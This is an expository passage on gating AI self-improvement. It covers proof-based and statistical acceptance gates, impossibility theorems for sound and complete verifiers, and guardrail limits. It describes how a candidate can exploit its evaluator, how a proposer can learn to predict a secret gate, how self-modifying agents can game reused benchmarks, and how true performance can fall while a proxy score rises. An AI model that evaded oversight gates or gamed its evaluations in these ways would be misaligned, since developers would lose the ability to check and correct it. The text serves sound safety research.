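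This guarantee extends over any number of rounds. If the second version preserves the results of the first, and the third preserves those of the second, the third preserves those of the first. The system never has to prove that its future judgements will be correct, so it avoids the Löbian obstacle. In Amin's design, the system can change the rules for accepting changes, but only through another gate one level up.

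Conservative extension would be far too strict for a model's weights, because almost every training step slightly changes the probabilities of existing answers. It suits the tools, permissions and gate code around the model better. A proof could show, for example, that every connection the agent opens goes through a routine that checks security certificates, whatever the model writes in its own instructions. In the poisoning experiment described at the start, such a proof would have protected the agent's own connections but would not have prevented later versions from writing insecure code for other people to run.

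Some proofs about the weights are feasible too if the changes are small. In the last layer of a language model, the score of each possible next token is the dot product of that token's weight vector and a vector $h$ that represents the text so far. Suppose that $h$ has a length of at most 10, and that on every prompt in a fixed list, the token that opens a refusal scores at least 2 higher than any other. If an update moves each weight vector by less than 0.1, each score changes by less than $0.1\cdot 10=1$. The gap between two scores then shrinks by less than 2, so the refusal token still has the highest score. This holds for every update of that size, whatever data produced it, as long as the rest of the network does not change.

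The proof covers only the first token of the replies to the listed prompts. It also becomes much weaker if training changes earlier layers, because later layers can amplify the effect. If each of 40 layers can multiply a disturbance by 1.5, together they can multiply it by $1.5^{40}$, about 11 million, and the largest update that the proof allows shrinks accordingly. Tighter calculations can enlarge this verified region of parameter space. A later section discusses how much a model can still learn within such a region.

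## What no automatic gate can decide

A gate that requires proofs rejects every good update that nobody can prove to be good. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that, for programs in general, no sound automatic gate can avoid rejecting some good updates. In its model, an agent is any program, such as a language model's weights together with the code that runs them. The true score $J$ is deliberately simple. A program $p$ has $J(p)=1$ if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when started on the input 0, and $J(p)=0$ if it outputs anything else or runs forever.

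The gate $V$ reads the full text of the incumbent $p$ and the candidate $q$, and outputs 1 to accept the candidate or 0 to reject it. It has to be a program itself and to reach a verdict on every pair, but there is no limit on how long it takes. Soundness and completeness then mean that, for all $p$ and $q$,

$$\text{sound: } V(p,q)=1 \Rightarrow J(q)>J(p), \qquad \text{complete: } J(q)>J(p) \Rightarrow V(p,q)=1 .$$

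### A candidate that does the opposite

Let the incumbent $p$ be a program that stops and outputs 0, so $J(p)=0$. Any gate the developers choose is a program, so a candidate can contain a copy of it. The proof uses a candidate $q$ that does two things on input 0.

1. It runs the gate on the pair $(p,q)$, with itself as the candidate.
2. It outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if the gate rejects.

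The first step always ends, because the gate always accepts or rejects. If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no better than the incumbent, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is a real improvement, so the gate is not complete. Every gate therefore fails on the candidate built from its own code.

It may seem impossible for $q$ to run the gate on its own text, since a text cannot contain a full copy of itself and anything more. Kleene's recursion theorem removes this difficulty. In the form given by Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, for any program $m$ with two inputs there is a program $m^*$ that does on each input what $m$ would do if its other input were the text of $m^*$. The trick is to store only part of the text and to rebuild the rest from it. An instruction in English can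 do the same:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction again. A coding agent has an easier way, because it can usually read its own files.

Rice's theorem already comes close to this result. It implies that, for any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack, no program can correctly decide in every case whether a given program has it. "Scores higher than the incumbent" is such a property once the incumbent is fixed. *The Self-Improvement Problem* acknowledges this and claims no new mathematical technique. Its proof adds an explicit recipe for turning any gate into a candidate that defeats it, which is a formal version of an agent learning to exploit its evaluator.

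The argument also works for any other true score that depends only on behaviour, as long as one agent scores higher than another. The candidate then behaves like the worse agent if the gate accepts it and like the better one if the gate rejects it, instead of outputting 0 or 1. So even a perfect definition of harm would not make a perfect automatic gate possible.

### Search, chance and secrecy

Developers do not need a correct verdict on every candidate if they can find one good candidate among many. The paper also considers a search program that receives the incumbent and the code that generates the candidates. The program must return a candidate that improves on the incumbent whenever one exists, and never return one that does not.

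It is also impossible to write a search program that finds an improvement whenever a generator proposes one and never returns a failure. Suppose a generator proposes one special candidate followed by endless copies of the incumbent. The special candidate runs the search program on this generator, outputs 0 if the search returns the special candidate, and outputs 1 otherwise. If the search returns the special candidate, it has returned a failure. If it returns anything else or nothing, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

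Random choices do not help. If a gate flips coins but always stops, it uses only a limited number of flips on each pair, so an ordinary program can go through all the possible sequences of flips and adopt the majority verdict. With ten flips, there are 1,024 sequences, and if 700 of them lead to acceptance, the program accepts. If the gate gave the wrong verdict on any pair with probability at most one third, the majority verdict would always be right, which the first theorem rules out. A gate that remembers earlier candidates also fails, because in each state of its memory it acts as a fixed gate, which some candidate defeats.

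Keeping the gate's code secret stops a proposer from copying it, but the candidate that defeats the gate still exists, so a guarantee for all candidates remains false. Secrecy also weakens over time, because a proposer can learn to predict the gate from past verdicts, reviewers' comments or direct questions. The construction fails if the proposer cannot condition on the gate at all, but *The Self-Improvement Problem* calls this a strong restriction. The restriction is especially hard to meet in a recursive loop, because the incumbent that makes the next proposal is a product of the gate's earlier verdicts.

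The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a program and a candidate cannot contain a copy of the person. This does not make people better judges. If a model could reliably predict a particular reviewer's decision on its update, it could use the prediction in place of the copied gate, and the same argument would apply to that reviewer.

### What a proof-checking gate misses

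No gate can be both sound and complete, so a sound gate must reject infinitely many improvements. If it rejected only finitely many, developers could add them to the gate as a list of exceptions, which would make it both sound and complete.

A proof-checking gate, such as the Gödel machine's, is sound if its axioms prove only true statements. A program could list every update that this gate would ever accept by going through all possible proofs. But no program can list every true improvement. An incumbent may score 0 only because it runs forever, and no program can confirm this in every such case. A program that could would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which Turing proved undecidable. The gate therefore misses infinitely many improvements, even if someone supplies every proof that exists.

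For this score, the only difficulty is establishing what the incumbent outputs. If developers know that it outputs 0, the proof for a better candidate only has to state the number of steps after which the candidate outputs 1. Every better candidate has such a proof, and the gate can check it by running the candidate for that many steps. The first theorem still holds, because a gate that isn't given this number has no way to determine when to stop running a candidate that hasn't yet produced an output.

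Safety requirements make the candidate's side hard too. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI agent and decides which of them may run. If a program must never perform a certain action, a violation can be proved simply by pointing to the step where it happens, but a proof of compliance has to cover everything the program will ever do.

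One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted. It passed all the tests, which ran for up to a million steps.

Some safe programs would lack certificates even if the gaps in present-day mathematics were filled. For any sound system of checkable safety certificates, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A certificate would make the program unsafe, so a sound system cannot contain one. The program therefore searches forever and is safe, but the system can never certify it. The program is also short. For four simple certifiers of 64 to 409 characters, it was about 940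 characters longer than the certifier.

### Testing with a time limit

Real gates stop a test after some time, so the problem becomes raising a bounded score $J_T(p)$, which is 1 if $p$ outputs 1 within $T$ steps and 0 otherwise. A search program can take the first $B$ proposals, give the generator $T_E$ steps to produce each one, run each candidate for $T$ steps, and return the first that scores higher than the incumbent. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that every candidate this search returns raises the bounded score. If all $B$ proposals arrive in time and at least one raises the score, the search returns one. With $B = 100$ and $T_E = T = 1$ million, the search takes at most 201 million steps, not counting the overhead of simulating programs.

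The candidate that does the opposite of the verdict no longer causes a problem. To compute the verdict, it would have to run the whole search, which takes longer than $T$ steps because the search has to run candidates for that long. The candidate would exceed the time limit before it could output anything, so its bounded score is 0 and the search correctly passes over it.

The theorem also extends to agents that act in a simulated environment, if the steps, actions and observations are finite in number and the gate can compute every probability and reward as an exact fraction. Developers cannot describe a language model's users this way, so for them the result covers only the simulation they have built.

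Pérez-Acle shows that reading the candidate's code instead of running it saves no time in the worst case. On a computer that can simulate programs efficiently, a checker that always predicts correctly whether a program will perform the forbidden action within $T$ steps needs a number of steps roughly proportional to $T$ for some programs. The proof again uses a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, which is possible whenever the prediction arrives early enough. In a demonstration with eight checkers and values of $T$ from 8 to 1,024, only the checker that simulated all $T$ steps was right about the program constructed against it. One that simulated half of them was wrong every time.

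Real computers are finite, but this also helps little in practice. In principle, running a deterministic program with $m$ bits of memory for $2^m$ steps settles whether it will ever misbehave, because by then it has stopped or returned to an earlier state. With only 300 bits, this is about $10^{90}$ steps. Franco and Gershenson find that the safety of an agent becomes decidable if its context, values and running time are bounded, but that the problem is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems.

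### A rising benchmark and a falling true score

The positive theorem guarantees progress only on the bounded score. *The Self-Improvement Problem* constructs a chain of updates that each raise this score and lower the true one. In an example with six tasks, the true score counts the tasks that a program eventually solves, and the bounded score counts those it solves within the time limit. The table shows four successive versions of the program.

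| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_0$ | none | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | none | 0 | 6 |
| $p_1$ | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| $p_2$ | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 2 | 4 |
| $p_3$ | 1, 2, 3 | none | 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 3 |

The first version solves every task, but always just after the time limit, so its bounded score is 0. The first update makes the program fast on task 1 but unable to solve task 6. On the benchmark this is a pure gain, because task 6 already counted as a failure. The second update makes the program fast on task 2 but unable to solve task 5, and the third makes it fast on task 3 but unable to solve task 4. None of the programs examines the gate or tries to deceive it, yet a gate that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts all three updates, which together halve the true score.

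The damage is limited in this example because the benchmark can only undercount solved tasks. Any task the program solves within the time limit also counts towards the true score, so the true score can never be lower than the bounded score. After three accepted updates, the bounded score is at least 3, and so is the true score. If the bounded score rose to 6, the program would again solve all six tasks. A proxy that counts failures as successes gives no such protection. In the earlier example of programs that cheated on their tests, the pass rate approached 100% while the share of correct programs fell towards zero.

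The paper recommends keeping the short time limit for routine decisions and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. With a slightly longer limit, $p_0$ would score 6 and $p_3$ only 3, so the loss would be obvious. But a longer test can still miss losses that appear only after its limit, and the paper does not establish how fast the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of these tests. For an AI system, a slow success might be a precaution that becomes useful only months later, such as keeping backups. A gate that tests each version for an hour would count the precaution as wasted time.

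### How much the worst case matters

The impossibility theorems apply to gates that have to be right about all programs. They show that every such gate fails on some candidates, but not how often it will meet one. To get some idea of this, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% of them performed the forbidden action. Among the longest unsafe programs, a test of 8 steps missed 30%, a test of 16 steps missed 3%, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

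These figures probably make testing look more reliable than it would be in a self-improvement loop. They leave out the programs whose safety the experimenter's methods could not determine, which may include the most troublesome ones. More importantly, a training loop favours whatever has passed the gate before, rather than proposing programs at random, so it can drift towards programs the gate wrongly passes even if no component represents the gate or aims to defeat it.

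Developers can still have a one-sided guarantee if they accept that the gate will reject some good candidates. Pérez-Acle points out that a gate needs only a checkable set of programs that includes everything it must admit and nothing forbidden. It may admit or reject any other harmless program. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, already works this way, admitting only programs it can prove safe. Developers could similarly let a self-improving agent change a few numerical settings within ranges they have proved safe, while the gate rejects all other changes without examining them.

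Another option is to control what a program does instead of predicting it. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on a fixed list of actions without error if it sees every action beforehand and can stop it. This holds even though no program can tell in advance which programs will attempt those actions. For example, a monitor can block every connection to an address that is not on an approved list. It cannot enforce "never send a harmful message" in the same way, because it would have to judge whether each message is harmful before delivery, and there may be no program that can always decide this.

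### Claims about guardrails that go further

Several papers apply Gödel's and Rice's theorems to guardrails, the filters that check a model's prompts or outputs. Amer and colleagues show that if a model can produce every finite text, an automatic guard on its outputs can block all forbidden texts and pass all others exactly when the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some program can always tell whether a text is forbidden. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on all false statements of arithmetic is not. If the policy is undecidable, every automatic guard wrongly blocks or passes infinitely many texts.

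A guard can make infinitely many errors and still err very rarely. For any model, some finite list of texts accounts for 99.9% of its outputs. A guard that passes the permitted texts on this list and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden text through, and it blocks a permitted one at most 0.1% of the time. Amer and colleagues use this argument to show that their theorem sets no minimum average error. Such a guard is not a practical design, because if the policy is undecidable, no general method can sort the texts on every such list into permitted and forbidden. A low average error also gives little protection against attackers, who search for the rare errors.

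Other papers reach stronger conclusions than their proofs support. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) used the halting problem to argue that no program can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), although pessimistic about containment, notes that this proof covers only arbitrary programs. Franco and Gershenson claim in their title that agent safety "cannot be verified", but their proof has the same limit. They show that every predictor of safety is wrong about some agent, one that runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite. This rules out a predictor that works for all agents, but not a proof that one particular agent is safe. Despite its title, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) draws the same distinction and concludes that computational limits do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

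Vassilev (2025, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*) claims Gödel's theorem implies that any set of guardrails will let some harmful prompts through. The argument is about statements of the form "no program of at most $n$ bits outputs the prompt $x$", where $x$ is a forbidden prompt.

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because one can always lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless text. Only finitely many programs have at most $n$ bits, so the statement is true for all but finitely many forbidden prompts.
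2. Suppose that a reliable proof checker accepted a proof of such a statement. A program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found this case, and output the prompt.
3. Apart from a fixed part, this program only has to store the number $n$, which takes about 20 bits if $n$ is a million. For large $n$, the program is therefore shorter than $n$ bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program of that length can output.
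4. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof, even though most of the statements are true.
5. Therefore, some harmful prompts evade every policy.

The first four steps hold if a program can list the forbidden prompts, as the search in the second step requires. The fifth does not follow from them, because the unprovable statements are about how far a prompt can be compressed, and a guardrail can block a prompt without this information. For example, a simple filter can perfectly enforce a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "explosive", even though the same unprovable statements exist for the prompts it blocks.

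Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length has a further error. If short programs can output all the forbidden prompts, the statement about compression is false for every forbidden prompt. Vassilev then counts the checker's failure to confirm a false statement as support for a theorem that is supposed to be about true statements. Attackers often get past real guardrails, and Vassilev describes many of their methods, but this is evidence about particular filters, not a consequence of Gödel's theorem.

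*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the claim most relevant to recursive loops. It models self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. Under certain conditions on the rule, it proves that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether one step of self-modification leaves their safety status unchanged. This is a valid application of Rice's theorem. (The paper is less reliable on logic: it places Peano arithmetic, usually formulated as a first-order theory, beyond first-order logic.) The paper concludes from its result that no algorithm can predict whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after the next step, and that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

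A small example refutes both conclusions. Call a program safe if it outputs a number other than 7 on a certain input, and let each self-modification add 1 to all its outputs. This rule meets all the paper's conditions. For arbitrary programs, the effect of a step on safety is indeed undecidable, because a program may never produce an output. But a program known to be safe does produce one, so we can run it, and the next version will be unsafe if the output is 6 and safe otherwise. A program that starts at 10 will then output 11, 12, 13 and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet a one-line proof shows that it is safe in every future round.

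## Statistical certificates for a sequence of updates

A statistical gate runs the incumbent and the candidate on a random sample of tasks, and accepts the candidate if it does so much better that luck is an unlikely explanation. The gate does not provide a proof that covers every input a system might receive. It rejects many good candidates and occasionally accepts a bad one, so the impossibility theorems do not rule it out. It can still limit the probability of a wrong acceptance, but keeping that limit over a long sequence of updates takes care.

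### Why testing each update at 5% is not enough

Scientists often call a result significant if chance alone would produce it at most 5% of the time. If a gate applies this standard to a series of useless candidates, the chance of accepting at least one rises from 64% over 20 rounds, as calculated earlier, to 99.4% over 100. The problem remains when some candidates are good. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes to itself, of which 10 are real improvements and 990 achieve nothing. A test with 90% power, the chance of recognising a real improvement, accepts nine of the good changes and about 50 of the useless ones, so roughly 85% of the accepted changes are useless.

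In a recursive loop, a harmful update that is accepted also becomes part of the current system, so the next candidate only has to beat a weaker version.

Many self-improving agents use an even looser rule. They keep any change that raises their score on a small set of tasks, and they reuse the same tasks in every round. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes this as an agent "p-hacking" itself, like a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and publishes whatever looks significant. Suppose two versions are equally good, and on ten tasks exactly one of them succeeds, while their results on the rest are the same. The candidate wins more than half of the ten with probability 38%, so the rule accepts over a third of the changes that make no difference.

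ZayxShawn tested the rule on small language models whose prompts another model kept revising. When no large improvement was available, the rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. On a separate set of problems, 72% to 100% of these changes brought no improvement, and the most fragile model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

### A risk budget for the whole run

In *SGM*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose a Statistical Gödel Machine, a gate that limits the total risk over all rounds. They replace the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with a statistical test. They first posted the design in October 2025 and have since revised it considerably. Each test now has four steps.

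1. Freeze the incumbent and the candidate, and fix the test and its permitted error $\alpha_k$.
2. Draw new tasks at random and run both versions on each. Every task gives a paired difference $X_i$ between $-1$ and 1, which is positive if the candidate did better.
3. Test whether the true average difference $\mu$ is above zero. If it is not, the test may accept with probability at most $\alpha_k$.
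4. Install the candidate if it passes, and otherwise keep the incumbent. The gate deducts $\alpha_k$ from the budget in both cases.

Running both versions on the same tasks matters because some tasks are much harder than others. With separate samples, one version could look better just because it was given easier tasks.

The number $k$ counts these tests, not the rounds of the loop. Developers can first screen candidates on a few cheap tasks, and candidates that fail the screen use up no budget. The permitted error in test $k$ is

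$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)},$$

where $\delta$ is the risk budget for the whole run. With $\delta=0.05$, the first three tests may err with probability 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042. Since $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}=\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}$, nearly everything cancels in the sum, and after $K$ tests the gate has spent

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k=\delta\Big(1-\frac{1}{K+1}\Big)<\delta .$$

The guarantee follows in one line. Let $B_k$ be the event that test $k$ accepts a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. Given everything that happened before, $B_k$ has a probability of at most $\alpha_k$. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never larger than the sum of their probabilities, a fact called the union bound, so

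$$\Pr(B_1\text{ or }B_2\text{ or }\dots)\;\le\;\sum_k \Pr(B_k)\;\le\;\sum_k\alpha_k\;\le\;\delta .$$

With $\delta=0.05$, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change improves the true average score, however long the run lasts. When this holds, and the scoring method and task distribution stay the same throughout, the true average never falls from one version to the next.

The union bound holds even if the tests depend on one another. This is essential in a recursive loop, where earlier verdicts influence which candidates the system proposes. However, each test has to be valid given the whole history, so step 2 requires new tasks. If the gate reused one sample, the system could learn from past verdicts which answers score well on that sample.

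There are many other ways to divide a budget. Developers who know they will run exactly 100 tests could allow each an error of $\delta/100$, which would make the early tests stricter and the late ones more lenient than under Wu and colleagues' schedule. They do not claim that their schedule is better than other valid ones, and the statistical methods in their gate were already well established.

### A test that may stop at any time

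In an ordinary statistical test, the experimenter fixes the sample size beforehand. If the experimenter instead checks the result after every batch and stops as soon as it looks good, each check adds another chance of a false positive, and the actual error rate can be far above the nominal 5%. Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem, and the simplest of them works like a series of bets.

An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of it on the candidate in every comparison. After $n$ comparisons, the bettor has

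$$E_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda X_i).$$

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, these bets are at best fair, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. For example, with $\alpha=0.05$, a bettor who stops on reaching 20 can get there at most 5% of the time, because otherwise the expected final wealth would exceed $0.05\cdot20=1$. The gate can therefore check the wealth after every comparison and accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha_k$.

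With $\lambda=\tfrac12$, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, a loss halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. A candidate can reach a wealth of 20 with eight wins in a row, but the threshold in the tenth test of the Statistical Gödel Machine is 2,200, which takes 19.

ZayxShawn uses this test with $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and a 5% error for every candidate, but without a risk budget. The guarantee therefore covers each candidate separately, and ZayxShawn says that it doesn't limit the error over a run. The method also reuses its development problems from round to round, so even the guarantee for a single candidate is doubtful if the proposals have adapted to those problems. In an experiment with one large improvement among many useless changes, the gate accepted the improvement and nothing else in all five runs. An ordinary paired test with a fixed sample size did equally well.

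The size of the stake affects which improvements the test can detect. With $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the logarithm of the wealth rises on average only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the comparisons that aren't ties. A candidate that wins 60% is better than the incumbent, but the bettor will typically lose money on it. Smaller stakes can detect smaller improvements but need more comparisons to detect large ones.

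Wu and colleagues calculated how often a test with stake $\lambda=0.2$ and at most 512 comparisons accepts a candidate with a true gain of 0.10. The probability is 28.7% at an error level of 5%, and 4.6% at the stricter level used for the tenth test. At that stricter level, no valid test with the same number of comparisons could exceed 14.6%. The low power is therefore partly due to the choice of stake, but 512 comparisons are also too few for any valid test to have high power at this level.

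The first version of the Statistical Gödel Machine wrongly carried the bettor's wealth over from one candidate to the next. A very good candidate could raise the wealth far above the threshold, and a slightly worse successor could then pass because the remaining wealth was still above it. The current version resets the wealth to 1 for every candidate.

### What the evidence costs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple estimate of how many comparisons a gate needs. For $n$ paired differences between $-1$ and 1, a valid test accepts the candidate if their average exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)/n}$. To accept a candidate with a true gain of $g$ with probability at least $1-\beta$, it is enough to have

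$$n=\frac{2}{g^2}\Big(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\Big)^2 .$$

Suppose the budget is $\delta=0.05$, the true gain is 0.02 (for example, two more solved tasks per hundred) and the power is 90%. In the first test, $\alpha_1=0.025$, so $\ln(1/\alpha_1)=3.69$, and $\ln(1/\beta)=2.30$. The square roots of these two values add up to 3.44, and the square of that sum is 11.8. Multiplying by $2/0.02^2=5{,}000$ gives about 59,000 comparisons. The table shows how the number grows.

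| Test | Permitted error $\alpha_k$ | Paired samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 59,000 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 92,000 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 126,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $5\cdot10^{-14}$ | 249,000 |

The millionth test needs only about four times as many samples as the first, because the sample size depends on the logarithm of the permitted error. The size of the gain matters much more. Detecting a gain of 0.002 takes 100 times as many samples as detecting a gain of 0.02, or 5.9 million in the first test. Once a system has made its large improvements, certifying the smaller ones that remain will therefore take many more samples.

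Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it allows for the two versions disagreeing on every task. If they agree on 90% of tasks and the developer uses a standard paired test, the first test needs only about 2,600 samples to detect a gain of 0.02. Developers usually have a rough idea of how often two versions disagree, so they can plan for the smaller sample size.

For rare failures, however, no clever choice of test avoids large samples. Suppose that a system fails independently with probability $p$ in each trial. It gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$, and setting this to 0.05 gives

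$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

By the rule of three, if no failure occurs in $n$ independent trials, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For the 300 refused requests in the earlier example, this gives a rate below 1%. To certify a failure rate below one in a million, developers need about three million trials with no failures. At the error level of the tenth test in the table, they need 7.7 million. They also have to repeat the trials for every candidate.

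A certified gain in the average score gives little information about such failures. If a new version of an agent solves two more tasks per hundred but deletes the user's files once in 10,000 tasks, its average score is almost certainly higher, so accepting it would be correct under the gate's criterion. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not limit rare catastrophic losses.

### Experiments with the Statistical Gödel Machine

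Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a numerical problem small enough that they could calculate every true score. A program approximates the integrals of 36 known functions by dividing the range into intervals. It solves a task if its error is within a tolerance. Each proposal changes the number of intervals. The table shows the results of 2,000 simulated runs per policy with a tolerance of 0.001.

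| Policy | Runs with a wrong adoption | Final success rate | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after a short screening | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirm each candidate at 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirm with a risk budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Every run that went wrong under screening adopted at least one change that lowered the true success rate. Testing promising candidates on a larger sample prevented this. Adding a risk budget made no visible difference to the results and required slightly more evaluations. With a tolerance of 0.0001, screening alone also led to no wrong adoptions and reached the same final success rate as the other two testing policies, so the extra evaluations had no benefit. By the rule of three, zero errors in 2,000 runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.15%.

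A budget made more difference in simulations with 40 rounds and a mixture of good, neutral and harmful candidates. With the budget, 0.15% to 0.20% of runs contained a wrong adoption, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when the gate tested every candidate at 5%. Almost all the errors it prevented were adoptions of neutral changes, so it prevented very little harm. The budget also reduced progress. In settings where the best candidates had a gain of only 0.10, the gate accepted about 0.3 good changes per run with a budget and 1.3 without one.

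Forty rounds of testing at 5% produced errors in fewer than 5% of runs, partly because each run had 12 neutral candidates on average and the screening removed more than two thirds of these. The gate also checked the wealth only three times, which makes the betting test err less often than its limit allows. Other loops may have many more neutral candidates, and testing each at 5% would not guarantee that fewer than 5% of their runs contain an error.

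The researchers also ran the gate on an actual training loop with ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories. They first trained an image classifier for 90 passes through the training data. In each of two rounds, they trained three copies of the incumbent for another 20 passes with different learning rates, which set the size of the training steps. They chose the best copy on one set of images and compared it with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a second set.

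In the first test, with a permitted error of 0.025, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the incumbent was right on 954. The gate accepted the candidate for this gain of 11.9 percentage points, and it became the starting point for round two. The next candidate had scored 0.4 points higher than the new incumbent when the researchers chose it, but in the test only the candidate was right on 401 draws and only the incumbent on 405, so the gate rejected it. On a third set of images, not used in these decisions, the accepted candidate raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, while the rejected one would have added only 0.04 points.

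This shows that the procedure works from end to end, but the decisions were easy. Lowering the learning rate late in training is standard and often brings a large gain. Wu and colleagues also note that a plain 5% test would have rejected the second candidate too. One run with two tests can't show whether the total error stays within the budget over a long sequence.

The revision also withdraws some evidence from the first version. In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported a certified gain of 5.5 points on the image collection CIFAR-100 after 30 pairs of training runs. They now say that this figure came from a different baseline comparison and that the matched pairs show a gain of 1.5 points. They no longer count their gains on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 or a simulated lunar lander as certified.

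### Bio-creep and other early work on repeated approval

Gates with a stated error probability are older than the current interest in self-improving models. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) developed one for reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The user sets a minimum performance and an error probability $\delta$, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy that performs below the minimum is at most $\delta$. An incremental version repeats the procedure to obtain a series of improvements.

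*High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally gave $2\delta$ as the upper bound on the error over $k$ repetitions. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to $k\delta$. For $\delta=0.05$, the misprinted bound was 10% for any number of repetitions, while the correct bound reaches 100% after 20 repetitions and no longer guarantees anything. A decreasing schedule like that of Wu and colleagues is one way to avoid this.

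Another problem arises when a gate tolerates small losses. Medical regulators allow this in non-inferiority trials, where a new treatment passes if it is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. If every treatment only has to match its immediate predecessor, a series of small losses can add up, a process known as bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied it for diagnostic software whose manufacturer keeps proposing updates. (This is a different Feng from the lead author of the work on imperfect verifiers.)

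In one of their simulations, the software was scored on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if neither score fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose. Each proposal lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. Each step looks acceptable on its own, but two steps together lower both scores by 1.25 points, and 20 steps lower both by 12.5. A gate that compared each proposal only with the latest approved version let the software get steadily worse.

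Comparing every proposal with the original version limits the total decline to the allowed margin, but the software can still lose everything it has gained since. In a simulation where proposals alternated between getting better and getting worse, this policy had the highest error rate and the lowest average performance. Feng and colleagues therefore require a new version to be acceptable compared with all earlier approved versions, and offer two guarantees.

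One policy limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 over 15 time points, so a run ten times as long could contain about two bad approvals. With an unlimited window, the gate would use up its allowance for bad approvals and never regain any, until no candidate could realistically pass. Statisticians call this alpha-death. It results from the conflict between limiting risk and continuing to improve, which the next section discusses.

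The other policy limits the number of bad approvals relative to the number of proven improvements. Whenever a version is shown to be better than the current benchmark, it becomes the new benchmark and the gate regains some of its budget. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks instead of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two equally acceptable versions. Both policies reduced bio-creep in the simulations without greatly reducing the approval of good updates.

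The Statistical Gödel Machine accepts only strict improvements, so bio-creep cannot occur in the score it tests unless a test gives a wrong result, though other scores can still decline.

### Later gates for self-changing agents

Recent agents mostly change their harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around a fixed language model. In *Self-Harness* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues accept a change if the agent's success rate rises on at least one of two task sets and falls on neither. The final harness beat the initial one on both sets in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. Gains of this size are unlikely to be luck alone, but the scores are probably somewhat too high because the same two sets were used to select the changes. The acceptance rule has no error budget. If several changes pass in one round, the system merges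 them. Changes that help individually may interfere with each other, so a certificate would have to cover the merged version.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds directly on the work of Wu and colleagues and adds a correction for a problem they leave open. A change to an agent can also change the situations it later has to deal with, for instance because users bring harder tasks to a better agent. The gate therefore accepts a change only if

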